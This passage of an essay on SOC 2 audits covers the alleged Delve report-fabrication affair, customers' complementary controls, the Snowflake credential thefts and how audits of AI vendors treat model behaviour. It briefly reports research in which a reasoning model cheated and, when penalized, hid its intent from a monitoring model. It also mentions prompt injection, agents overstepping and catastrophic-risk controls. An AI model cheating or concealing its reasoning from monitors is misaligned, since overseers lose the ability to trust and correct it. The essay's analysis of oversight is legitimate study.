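Large companies spend a lot on these examinations. Schoenfeld (2024), in *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, found that 29% of S&P 500 companies had a SOC audit. He collected reports on listed American companies by hand because the US securities regulator doesn't gather them. He also measured, partly from the wording of annual reports, how much each company's business involved managing data for corporate customers, and this measure predicted whether the company had an audit.

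He then compared the audit-related fees the companies paid their accounting firms, which are separate from the fee for the main audit. After adjusting for industry and other differences between companies, he found that a SOC audit was associated with about $900,000 a year in extra fees, an increase of 70%. At an assumed $300 an hour, that would pay for 3,000 hours of work. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported paying $6.2 million for SOC audits in 2018.

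Schoenfeld reasons that if managers buy these audits only when the benefits exceed the costs, the fees put a lower bound on the benefits. That seems right, but the benefit to the company may simply be a contract with a customer who insists on a report, and a careless examination would win the same contract for less money. Schoenfeld also points out that SOC auditors work under the same independence requirements as auditors of financial statements. Those requirements bar many conflicts of interest, but in both kinds of audit the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

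Readers of the report don't see the auditor's work, and a clean opinion looks much the same after 20 hours of work as after 3,000. A careful auditor charges more and is more likely to find exceptions, which the provider then has to show its customers. A provider that only needs a document to close a sale therefore has good reason to choose a less careful auditor, unless its customers can tell the difference.

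Some customers do question what they read in these reports. KPMG describes a provider that considered an exception in its access controls low-risk and then had to answer repeated questions from customers and their auditors. Jeff Cook, a member of the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, told the Journal of Accountancy that a report a business partner rejects is "not worth the paper it's on". But the same article describes cheap reports that satisfy a contract despite obvious deficiencies, so many customers evidently accept them.

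Providers now often come to an auditor through a software company. Dozens of these companies sell tools that help a provider prepare for a SOC 2 examination, and some promise "compliance" within weeks or hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign a report, so they send their customers to accountants, often at small firms. An accountant who gets most of their work this way has to keep the software company happy as well as the client. Terry O'Brien, another member of the working group, said of some high-volume firms that any five of their reports are identical except for the client's logo.

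### The Delve affair

Delve is an American start-up, founded in 2023, that sells software of this kind. It went through the start-up programme Y Combinator in 2024 and raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, hundreds of its clients received an email claiming that Delve had publicly exposed a spreadsheet with links to their confidential audit reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. In a letter to clients a few days later, Delve's chief executive conceded that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, and said that it contained links to draft reports. The chief executive called the email's claims false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

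In March 2026 an employee of one of the clients published an analysis of the leaked files under the pseudonym DeepDelver. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about scanning devices in 493 of them. The sentence is in the system description, which each client is supposed to write about its own system. Shared wording there is embarrassing but not strong evidence of fraud, because companies often start from a template.

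The shared test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak gave the same procedures and conclusions. All 259 recorded that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents "because there no security incidents reported", with the same missing verb. They also all recorded that no significant change in staff roles had occurred and that no customer had left. If each company had a 10% chance of a significant staff change during the period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be 0.9^259, or less than one in 500 billion.

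DeepDelver's most serious allegation is that the conclusions came before the evidence. Some drafts already contained the auditor's verdict and test results when the client had not yet supplied its signature, its description of itself or a diagram of its system, so those results can't have come from testing the system.

DeepDelver also claims, from experience as a client, that Delve's software offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment with ten default risks. When DeepDelver's employer forgot to enrol some of its staff before the observation period began, Delve allegedly marked their training and background checks as complete. DeepDelver also alleges that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went to one of two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the blog Development Corporate.

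A buyer might have become suspicious from the price alone. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 with a second certification and 200 hours of security testing included. At Schoenfeld's rate of $300 an hour, $6,000 pays for 20 hours. A start-up is much simpler to examine than an S&P 500 company, but even if the whole fee had gone to the security testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

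DeepDelver isn't a neutral witness. DeepDelver's employer signed policies it knew to be inaccurate and kept quiet when Delve's software gave a prospective customer false answers about the employer's security. If anything, these admissions make the account more believable. They are also useful evidence of how buyers treated the report. Quite a few large customers never opened it, while others demanded proof of its contents, and the employer lost several deals as a result.

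Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that it does not issue reports and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions. It also says that the allegedly fabricated evidence was standard templates and that clients can choose their own auditors.

This defence would work if the auditors did their own tests and replaced the draft results with real ones. The leaked drafts alone don't show whether they did. If the auditors signed the drafts unchanged, blaming the auditors would not help Delve much, because somebody still wrote test results for companies that nobody had tested. The auditors would also have failed at the one task that only they may perform.

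Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and asked the founders to leave the programme, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. In a video on 4 April, the founders apologized for "inconveniences" and offered free repeat audits, but also accused a "malicious actor" of taking company data.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, was among thousands of companies affected by a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a widely used piece of open-source software. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. Contractors whose data Mercor held filed five lawsuits within a week, and Newsham and Rollet (2026) reported in *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach* that one of them also seeks to hold Delve liable. In *White and Beltran v. Mercor.io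 Corp.*, in the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, the plaintiffs allege in their amended complaint of 5 April that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports.

The plaintiffs' connection to the report is indirect. Mercor was not Delve's customer, and the contractors had presumably never seen LiteLLM's report. It is also unclear whether an honest examination would have prevented the attack. The attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM and distributed malicious versions for about 40 minutes. A careful auditor might have noticed that those credentials were poorly protected, or might have sampled 25 items and found no problems.

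When ComplianceHub.wiki summarized the five suits in April 2026, no court had found any defendant liable. WeMoral lists another class action naming Delve, filed in the Northern District of California on 21 April. The law firm Hausfeld filed a suit over the Mercor breach in the same court on the same day, according to its *Mercor Data Breach*. The two may be the same suit, but it is unclear whether Delve is a defendant in Hausfeld's.

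### The AICPA's measures and the tool vendors' defence

The AICPA's working group warned about fast and easy reports in February 2026, a month before DeepDelver's article. Sean Linton, the group's chair, said tool vendors were trying to dictate how accountants perform examinations without understanding the standards accountants must follow. The AICPA was also considering a SOC Quality Center, which firms could join to earn a mark of quality.

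Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* followed in April with ethics guidance that covers contracts between accountants and tool vendors. An accountant's independence may be at risk if most referrals come from one vendor, if the vendor sets the deadline, or if it sells the examination in a package and fixes the fee. Some contracts require the accountant to pay the vendor for access to evidence, or forbid either side to disparage the other, which could stop the accountant from telling a client about a problem. Advertising a "100% pass rate" may also break the rules, and accountants remain responsible even if the vendor does the advertising. If no safeguard is enough, the accountant must decline the work or withdraw from it.

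In May the AICPA issued guidance on peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. Looking at a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A copied report can look normal until someone compares it with another. If the timetable looks unreasonable or there are other warning signs, the reviewer may now compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical whatever the client's business, the work does not conform to professional standards. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early in the process, starting on 1 June.

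Comparing five files would very probably expose copying on the scale that DeepDelver alleges. But peer review happens after customers have relied on the reports, and the provider still picks the auditor. The follow-up consists of measures such as changes to the audit firm's quality system or an outside review of completed work. The AICPA also has no direct authority over tool vendors that aren't accounting firms, so it has to work through the accountants who sign contracts with them.

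The tool vendors say that they make SOC 2 examinations more efficient and open them to more companies, and the AICPA's working group partly agrees. An accountant can connect a tool to the client's systems and collect evidence directly, instead of asking the client for dozens of screenshots. Software could also check all 1,000 starts of the vendor's model, which would eliminate the 11% margin that a sample of 25 leaves. Such a check counts as independent evidence only if the auditor confirms that the tool reads the complete record and then judges the results without a prefilled conclusion.

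## What the customer has to do with the report

Even a thorough service auditor leaves the customer's own controls untested. Suppose a small federal agency uses ARC, the Treasury office that KPMG examined, to pay its invoices and run its accounting system. The agency is imaginary, but ARC's objectives and the tasks it assigns to its customers are real.

### Reading the report

The agency first checks that the report covers the service it buys. Deloitte's customer guide, *Reviewing third-party SOC reports*, warns that readers who don't follow the jargon may fail to identify which services they use, and then obtain and rely on the wrong report. The agency therefore has to check that ARC's description includes the services, systems and locations it uses. It should also look there for the files ARC sends it. If the agency closes its books each month from a list of payments that ARC produces,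 it needs to know whether KPMG tested how ARC produces the list, because ARC could pay every invoice correctly and still send an incomplete list.

Then the agency compares the report's dates with its own financial year. KPMG's report covers July 2024 to June 2025, while the federal financial year runs from October to September, so the report covers the first nine months of the agency's 2025 year but not July, August and September.

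The agency next considers the opinion and the exceptions. A qualification about personnel paperwork hardly matters to an agency that only buys payment services. But an exception that KPMG considered too minor to affect its opinion may matter a lot to one agency, because KPMG wrote for all of ARC's customers. Deloitte suggests asking which objective the exception affects, whether another control in the report limits the damage, and whether anyone checked if the weakness did any harm. If the agency decides that an exception is irrelevant, it should write down why.

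Providers often respond to exceptions by promising a fix. These responses can appear in an unaudited part of the report, so the agency should check whether KPMG tested the fix or ARC only says that it works.

### Mapping the agency's own controls

The agency goes through ARC's list of customer tasks, crosses out those for services it doesn't use, and records why. For each remaining complementary user entity control (CUEC), it names its own control that meets it, the person who runs that control, and the record the control produces. It then tests whether each control operated during the year.

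Some items are too vague to test as written. ARC asks for "timely" notice of departing employees, so the agency has to choose a deadline, in this case two working days. ATPI asks customers to comply with their contracts, which is harder to test because no particular record would show that they had done so. A customer that can't work out which record to look for should ask the provider what the item means.

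Three rows of the agency's table might look like this:

| ARC's assumption | ARC objective it supports | Agency's control and owner | Record | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps ARC supplied with a list of people who may approve invoices | Payments are authorized and accurate | Finance director reviews and signs the list every quarter | Signed lists | Pass: all four lists signed and sent |
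| Invoices show the correct dates for receipt and acceptance of goods | Payments are authorized and accurate | Receiving officer compares each invoice with the delivery note | Delivery notes filed with invoices | Pass: 25 of 25 sampled invoices matched |
| The agency tells ARC about departing employees in good time | ARC protects its systems from unauthorized access | Personnel manager asks ARC to close the account within two working days | Copies of requests | **Fail: of 12 leavers, nine reported on time, one after three weeks, two never** |

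The agency found the two missing requests because it started from the personnel office's list of leavers and not from the copies of requests.

The failure in the third row undermines ARC's objective on system access. KPMG's opinion on that objective depended on the agencies applying their own controls, and this agency didn't. The opinion is still correct, but the agency can't use it to conclude that former employees were kept out of its records.

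The agency asks ARC to close the two open accounts and supply the sign-in history for all three late or missing cases. If a former employee signed in after leaving, somebody has to review that person's activity. If one of the former employees could approve invoices, the payment objective and the first row are in doubt too. The finance director signed all four lists, but a signed list can still include someone who has left, and the test covered only the signature.

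The row still fails even if the history shows no sign-ins at all. Similarly, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls, doesn't let an auditor infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. The agency might now have its personnel software send the requests automatically, but a repair in September doesn't fix the previous eleven months.

Deloitte also advises customers to consider their own failures together with the provider's exceptions under the same objective. For example, if KPMG had found that ARC sometimes took a week to close an account, the employee whom the agency reported after three weeks could have kept access for four weeks.

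The customer may need controls that the provider did not think to list. For example, the agency could compare ARC's payments with its own orders every month. This might catch a payment made by a former employee, regardless of which control failed to keep that person out.

### Subcontractors and the missing months

KPMG didn't test the controls at Oracle, which runs ARC's accounting database, so the agency needs Oracle's report as well. It can work out which parts of that report matter from the controls ARC assumes Oracle operates. It then checks Oracle's services, dates, exceptions and assumptions about customers, as it did for ARC. ARC will have to meet some of those assumptions, and the agency may have to ask how it does so. If Oracle has no suitable report, the agency has to find other evidence.

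For July to September, the agency can ask ARC for a bridge letter, in which a provider states whether its controls have changed materially since the audited period. A bridge letter is easy to get, but it is only the provider's word. For a long gap, Deloitte suggests that the customer monitor the provider more closely, ask it to have its auditor do extra tests, or press it to change the period of future reports. A small customer may not have enough influence to get the extra tests or the new reporting period. It also may not be able to run its own tests at the provider unless its contract includes a right to audit.

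ARC's next annual report should cover those three months, but KPMG can't finish it until after June 2026, which is too late for the agency's 2025 accounts.

A three-month gap may be tolerable for an accounting system that changes slowly. But a model vendor could replace its model in that time, and a deployer would learn little about how the new model behaves from a letter stating that the vendor's controls hadn't changed.

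### What the customer's auditor must check

In a financial audit, a second examiner, called the user auditor, is supposed to look at the customer's side. The international standard for user auditors is ISA 402. The Hong Kong edition is *Audit Considerations Relating to an Entity Using a Service Organization* (2009), which the Hong Kong accountants' institute (HKICPA) has since updated to conform with the international text. Audits of US federal agencies follow other rules, so the examples from here on are companies instead of the imaginary agency.

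Under ISA 402, the user auditor first considers whether the customer's own records provide enough evidence about the figures. If they do, the auditor may not need to rely on the provider's controls. An auditor who uses a Type 2 report as evidence that the provider's controls worked has to decide which CUECs are relevant, find out whether the customer has designed and implemented them, and test whether they operated.

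If the provider's report leaves out a subcontractor's services and those services matter to the accounts, the standard applies in full to that subcontractor. The standard sets no maximum gap between the report's period and the customer's year, but it says that evidence may weaken as the tested period gets shorter and the tests get older. If the service auditor's tests fall entirely outside the customer's year, the user auditor can't rely on them without doing further work.

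The user auditor must also be satisfied that the service auditor is competent and independent of the provider, and may check with the service auditor's professional body. This should make it harder to pass off reports like those DeepDelver describes, at least when the reader is an auditor. The PCAOB suggests more direct checks in AS 2601, its rule for user auditors, such as visiting the service auditor or reviewing the audit programme and working papers. But under ISA 402, a user auditor who wants to discuss an exception with the service auditor has to go through the customer and needs the provider's approval.

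AS 2601 is less explicit about the customer's controls. Its instructions to user auditors don't mention CUECs by name, but they make the user auditor responsible for evaluating the service auditor's evidence and deciding how it affects control risk. AS 2201 is more explicit, but it applies only to audits in which the auditor also gives an opinion on the company's internal controls. It says that if the provider's report states that an objective might be achieved only if the company applies certain controls, the auditor should evaluate whether the company is applying them.

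If a failure there leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get into the accounts unnoticed, it is a material weakness, and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls. Investors can read that opinion, so management has a strong reason to take the list of CUECs seriously. Under ISA 402, the auditor may also report a missing CUEC to management and to the board or whoever else oversees the company.

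### SOC 2 has no user auditor

Nobody has a comparable duty under SOC 2. ISA 402 defines the user auditor as the auditor of the customer's financial statements, and a SOC 2 report mostly covers other subjects. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, gave examples of who uses these reports in a letter on attestation standards (CAQ, 2022). The examples include financial statement auditors as users of SOC 1 reports, and customers as users of both SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports.

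For example, a hospital that buys software to summarize patients' notes is supposed to operate any CUECs listed in the software company's SOC 2 report, but no outside accountant has to check that it does. The hospital's financial auditor may test who can get into the billing system, because billing affects the accounts, but that audit usually won't cover who can read the summaries.

There are some partial substitutes. A customer that is also a provider may have a SOC 2 report of its own, and its auditor may test some of the controls that its suppliers expect of it. In the chain from cloud host to hospital, this could cover the model vendor and the application company, but not the hospital, which sells no such service and has no reason to commission a report. The hospital's internal auditors or a regulator could test its controls, but neither SOC 2 nor the supplier's report requires them to.

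This weakens the analogy for AI. Most of the harm a model could do to a patient would never show up as an error in the hospital's accounts, so a vendor's safety evidence would resemble SOC 2 more than SOC 1. If AI companies copied SOC 2, an independent examiner would test the vendor's controls, but nobody would have to test the deployer's.

### Auditors who skipped the step

Even when the duty exists, some auditors don't carry it out. *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024), by staff of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, describes one case. A listed company used a provider to process and record its revenue transactions. The company's auditor relied on controls, including controls over the accuracy and completeness of the provider's data. The provider's SOC report specified CUECs that the company should have in place, but the auditor did not test whether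 they worked.

In another case, an outside firm kept the records for a company's benefit plan. The auditor used the firm's data on contributions to the plan without testing the data or the controls over them.

According to the same document, about 17% of the PCAOB's comment forms in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles included a failure to test properly whether data and reports were accurate and complete. This category is much wider than untested CUECs, which the staff don't count separately. It also includes failures to test data that the company produced itself. The 17% is not the share of audits with the problem, because inspectors use comment forms to first tell a firm about deficiencies they have observed, and an audit in which they observed none wouldn't produce a form.

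The findings therefore show that auditors sometimes skip the step, but not how often. They are still worrying, because these auditors had a written duty and a regulator that inspected their work. SOC 2 customers have neither when it comes to checking their list of CUECs, and I'd be surprised if they skipped that check less often on average.

When complementary user entity controls (CUECs) go untested, the reason is more likely that a long report with a clean opinion looks like complete evidence than that auditors lack access. CAQ (2017), in advice on auditing brokers and dealers, says that it can be hard to understand how a provider produces its information because the provider's systems are outside the company. But a CUEC is inside the company, where the company's auditor is already working.

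### The thefts from Snowflake's customers

In the spring of 2024, thieves used stolen usernames and passwords to break into the accounts of many customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. These accounts did not require anything beyond a username and password. Snowflake offered multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but let customers decide whether to require it.

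Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google Cloud, investigated the thefts and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, concluded that they did not result from a breach of Snowflake's own systems. TechTarget quotes its finding that exposed credentials were the root cause at every customer that hired Mandiant to respond. At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had a history of exposed credentials. Malware on computers outside Snowflake had captured most of the passwords, some as early as 2020. Regular password changes would have made the oldest ones useless.

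Press accounts differ on how many organizations the thieves hit. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reported that the campaign had affected about 165, while the summary above CRN's *Snowflake Customers Hit With 'Significant' Data Theft In Attacks* described suspected thefts from 165. The Mandiant statement that CRN quotes says only that Mandiant and Snowflake had notified "approximately 165 potentially exposed" organizations. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant Consulting's chief technology officer, said that the thieves had got into more than 100 customer tenants (customers' separate areas on the service), but neither his figure nor the number notified is a count of organizations that lost data.

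As with ARC's objective on access, whether MFA counts as a CUEC depends on how the provider words its promise. A provider that promises to admit only people the customer has authorized needs the customer to turn on MFA, so MFA is a CUEC. If the provider promises only to enforce the sign-in rules the customer chooses, MFA is not a CUEC, because the provider keeps its promise even if the customer leaves MFA off and the thief copies the data.

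Snowflake was in a better position than ARC is with departing employees, because every sign-in went through its own systems. Snowflake's *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (2026) describes a tool that shows each customer which of its users have signed in with only a password in the past 90 days. Snowflake could also refuse such sign-ins, and decided to after the thefts.

This took Snowflake much longer than it first planned. In June 2024 it was "developing a plan to require" MFA, according to CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks*. It made MFA the default for password sign-ins in new accounts from that October. Snowflake then announced that it would block password-only sign-ins for everyone by November 2025, including service users, which are accounts used by software rather than people.

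In May 2025, Snowflake (2025) extended the deadline to March 2026 for people who signed in through outside data-analysis tools. Snowflake's later timetable, in *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, put the final phase between August and October 2026, up to eleven months after the original deadline. Snowflake said customers had found the earlier milestones too complex. It let customers manage extensions through the new tool and exempted trial and reader accounts.

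Blocking passwords was difficult partly because it can break software that depends on them. Keboola, a data company whose service works with Snowflake, scheduled its own changeover to start on 7 September 2026. Keboola's *Snowflake Blocks All Password Authentication* warned customers that older workspaces and connections using passwords would stop working. A service user can't enter a code from a phone, so somebody has to move each one to another sign-in method.

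Snowflake's rule also leaves one part of the control with the customer. It doesn't apply to people who reach Snowflake through single sign-on, where their employer's login system verifies their identity. The employer still decides whether that system requires a second factor, and has to test that it does.

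## What audits of AI vendors cover today

A hospital that asks a large model vendor for independent evidence will usually receive a SOC 2 report. Nearly all of it covers the computer systems around the model. The auditor checks, for instance, whether an engineer who has left the company can still open the files that make up the model. The auditor also samples software changes to see whether a second engineer approved each one before release. If the vendor had a security incident during the audit period, the auditor checks whether staff followed the incident plan.

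SOC 2 has no criteria for what a model can do, how often it refuses dangerous requests, or how easily a persistent user can get around a refusal. If a user with a valid account gets the model to write malicious software, all the controls may still have worked: the user signed in properly, the vendor had approved that version of the model, and the log recorded the exchange. In that case the auditor has no exception to report.

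Of the controls a SOC 2 audit covers, those over changes relate most closely to the model's behaviour. A vendor may require its staff to run safety tests on every new model and get a manager's signature before release, and the auditor can check that both happened. But SOC 2 has no criterion for judging whether the tests were hard enough or whether the manager should have signed.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

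According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's latest SOC 2 Type 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. The previous report ended on 30 June 2025, so customers have no gap to cover. OpenAI doesn't mention processing integrity, the remaining trust services category and the one closest to covering whether a system's output is correct. That category might add little, though, because a vendor could arguably satisfy it by showing that each request reaches the right model and that the whole answer comes back, even if the answer is wrong.

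OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business and education products, six of which have ticks for all three audit programmes shown, including SOC 2. One of the six is the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The list names products, not models, so OpenAI could put a new model behind the API without changing the list.

OpenAI's portal also links to some of its own safety research. The researchers found that a second model can catch a reasoning model cheating by reading its written reasoning, but that penalizing "bad thoughts" led the model to hide its intent and didn't stop most of the misbehaviour. A deployer that wants to monitor a model this way needs to know that. OpenAI files the research under "General", separate from the compliance entries, and it falls outside the four categories the auditor examined.

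Anthropic lists Type 1 and Type 2 SOC 2 reports for its commercial products, along with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) says that Anthropic's business assistant and API run in a production environment that handles customers' requests and was assessed for a Type 2 report. It doesn't mention the systems on which Anthropic trains its models, where somebody could tamper with a model before any customer used it.

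Google issues only Type 2 reports under SOC 2. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* lists AI services such as Agent Assist and Agent Search among those the reports cover. A table that Google Cloud (2026) updated in July has a single column for the SOC 1, SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports, so readers can tell that a service is in scope but not which trust services categories the auditor applied to it.

A deployer can learn little about its own duties from any of this. OpenAI shows its full report only to customers who log in, and Anthropic asks readers to request copies. If these reports list complementary user entity controls (CUECs), a company still choosing between vendors may not see them until late in the process. The Texas document names some settings that only a customer can choose, such as each role's permissions and how long to keep data, but it presents them as product features, so a deployer could easily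 overlook them.

Google has published a division of duties. For each control in its Secure AI Framework, Google Cloud (2025) puts a column headed "What we do" beside one headed "What you should consider". For training data management, Google's column includes how it selects data for Gemini, its family of models, while the customer's column lists Google tools for controlling access and organizing data. A CUEC would state the customer's task and the objective that fails if the customer doesn't do it. Google's list doesn't, so a customer that has switched on every tool still can't tell whether it has done enough, or what would go wrong if it hadn't.

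### Can an accountant give an opinion on a model's output?

The AICPA has no AI-specific criteria in force, and its October 2026 draft won't apply before the end of 2027 even if the AICPA approves it. Until then, auditors assess model vendors against the same criteria they use for file storage companies.

One explanation for the gap, which is partly right, is that auditors can give assurance on the controls around an AI system but not on its output. Accountants have no standard for a good summary of a patient's notes, and a model may summarize the same notes differently another day. But they do give opinions on some things they can't judge alone, such as the value of a building that has received no offers. They bring in a specialist and use an agreed valuation method.

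Auditors could use the same approach to test some claims about a model. Suppose a vendor states that its model complies with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in a named collection. An auditor with technical help could draw 300 of those requests at random and run them. If the model refused all 300, this would support the claim at 95% confidence. The auditor's opinion would then cover the model's output, but only in response to that kind of request.

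An accountant can't test a claim that a model is "safe for hospitals", because nobody has said what result would show it to be false. What an accountant can assure therefore depends less on whether a claim is about the model's output than on whether the vendor has made it specific enough to test. Vendors have little commercial reason to make such specific claims in a SOC 2 report, where every customer would see a failed test.

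### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, has written a set of controls for AI. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with guidance for five roles. Four of the roles appeared in the hospital example. The model provider is the model vendor, the application provider makes the product that uses the model, and the cloud service provider supplies the computers. The AI customer uses the product and is usually the deployer. The fifth role, the orchestrated service provider, runs a platform that connects models to each other and to a company's other systems.

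One domain, with 13 controls, covers protecting the model itself from threats such as theft of its files and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. Much of the rest is ordinary company security. Bregkou compares the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents (systems that take actions on their own), and finds that 104 of the matrix's objectives have no counterpart there. By design, AIUC-1 leaves 97 of those to SOC 2 and similar schemes, because they concern things like buildings, staff and laptops. A vendor with a thorough SOC 2 report may therefore already have dealt with at least 39% of the matrix.

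Bregkou also compares the matrix with laws and official guidance. Only 50 of the 247 objectives have a full counterpart in the EU AI Act, and only 18 have one in the AI risk guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. The comparison doesn't show how much of the Act the matrix leaves out, so a vendor that meets all 247 objectives can't conclude that it complies with the Act.

Some checks on model vendors go well beyond the usual SOC 2 work. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor obtains a complete inventory of the models developed or modified during the audit period and compares it with the logs of training runs. The auditor then confirms that each model in a sample went through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail) before release. Comparing the inventory with the training logs makes it harder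 for a vendor to leave out a model it never tested.

Under the same guidelines, the auditor verifies that the vendor signs its model files and validates them before deployment. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered a file since the vendor signed it. The guidelines clearly make the vendor responsible for this check, which is nearly the same as the one nobody performed in the chain from cloud host to hospital. The auditor must also confirm that any existing SOC 2 report or similar audit covers the training environment. The Texas document leaves open whether this is true for Anthropic.

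### One control in the hands of three companies

The control called Output Validation, number AIS-10 in the matrix, is the one closest to a model's behaviour. It requires an organization to check what the AI produces and, where necessary, filter, change or block it. The Alliance gives every role the same wording but separate instructions for the auditor. The instructions for platforms are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026), and those for deployers in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026). The hospital's note-summarizing service might apply them as follows:

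| Role | What the auditor looks for | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Checks at the level of the model, including against a model that takes more actions than it should | The vendor tests whether the model can be led into giving dangerous instructions |
| Orchestrated service provider | Checks where models and services connect, including for unsafe output that arises from the combination | The platform blocks a summary that contains a command aimed at the records system |
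| AI customer | Checks suited to the organization's own uses, with roles and remedies written down | The hospital holds back any summary that omits a recorded allergy |

All three organizations must also conduct regular red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system, and use the findings to improve their checks. This improves on SOC 2 because an auditor who follows the instructions has to look at how the organization handles harmful output.

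The Alliance sets no pass mark, however. Each organization validates output "according to organisational policies and applicable laws and regulations", so a vendor with undemanding policies has an easier examination, as does a provider that writes narrow objectives for a SOC 1 report. The auditor verifies that the vendor measures how well its filter works, but the instructions don't set a minimum figure.

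ARC, the Treasury office that pays other agencies' invoices, lists CUECs, the tasks it needs from its customers, under each objective. The Alliance instead asks the vendor, the platform and the hospital each to run their own version of the same control, and its three sets of instructions for AIS-10 don't ask any of them to state what it assumes about the others. All three could therefore pass even if the vendor expects the hospital to catch missing allergies and the hospital expects the model to include them.

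Another control, on security boundaries for AI agents, divides the work better. The vendor's auditor reviews the model's refusals and the limits the vendor has documented. The platform's auditor checks that each agent can reach only the systems it needs, and simulates a misbehaving agent to see whether staff can freeze it. The hospital must approve each tool that uses agents, train its staff, and require its suppliers to document what their agents can do. The last requirement links the hospital's control to the vendor's, because the hospital's auditor has to look for a document the vendor should have written.

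The Alliance's matrix also addresses SOC 2's lack of a user auditor. Its control on independent assessments applies to AI customers as well as vendors, and calls for customers to commission an independent audit of their own use of AI at least once a year. The auditor must confirm that the customer doesn't rely solely on its providers' audits. But a hospital doesn't have to adopt the matrix unless someone with power over it insists.

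### How STAR for AI attaches the matrix to SOC 2

The Alliance's STAR programme (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) has a public registry where companies publish evidence that they meet the Alliance's controls. STAR began with cloud services, and the Alliance launched the AI version in October 2025. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) explains that the programme spares vendors from filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly for different buyers.

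At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its own controls, currently 320 questions long, and no outside auditor checks the answers. The company can earn an extra badge by submitting its answers to an automated scoring service called Valid-AI-ted, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. The service scores what the company has written about its system, so the badge is not equivalent to an audit.

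Level 2 of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* requires an outside assessment. A company can use SOC 2, an ISO standard for information security, an ISO standard for AI management, or a combination of these. Whichever route it takes, its questionnaire must also pass the automated scoring.

On the SOC 2 route, an accountant performs a SOC 2+ engagement, which is an ordinary SOC 2 examination with criteria added from another source. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the version that adds its AI Controls Matrix "SOC 2 + AICM". Its *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) covers the scope and criteria of these engagements and the competence and ethics expected of the accountant.

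A SOC 2+ report is probably the quickest way to get AI controls into a report that customers already know how to read. The accountant works under the usual rules on evidence and independence, and the vendor doesn't need to wait for the AICPA. But the report is only as reliable as the accountant's examination, which still covers only the vendor. Customers still have to operate and prove the controls that the matrix assigns to them.

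Few companies seem to have reached Level 2 so far. In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that Microsoft and Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, were the first two. Andesite, which sells AI tools to security teams, has since described itself as the third. Both announcements use the word "certification", which the Alliance usually reserves for the ISO routes, so it is unclear whether any of the three used SOC 2.

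Security Boulevard counts more than 3,400 assessments in the whole STAR registry as of May 2026, but names only four companies that had submitted to the STAR for AI programme: Anthropic, Microsoft, Zendesk and Sierra. Uptake among model vendors may be even lower than this suggests, since the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but no STAR for AI assessment. In March 2026, the Alliance's *Listings for OpenAI* (2024) included only the older questionnaire for cloud services.

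The Alliance's own plans suggest that the matrix doesn't yet cover the most serious risks. In April 2026 its sister foundation announced an annex on catastrophic risks, such as loss of human oversight and AI systems whose actions escalate out of control. Security Boulevard describes four phases that run to the end of 2027. The foundation planned first to write auditable controls on autonomy and containment, and then to develop tests of whether those controls hold under attack. Pilots with AI developers and other companies come next, followed by entries in the registry.

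The most important part of an audit is testing whether the vendor's controls work. An auditor can easily confirm that a vendor has a procedure for shutting down an agent, but a deployer needs to know whether the procedure works on an agent that is misbehaving.

### A report for every layer

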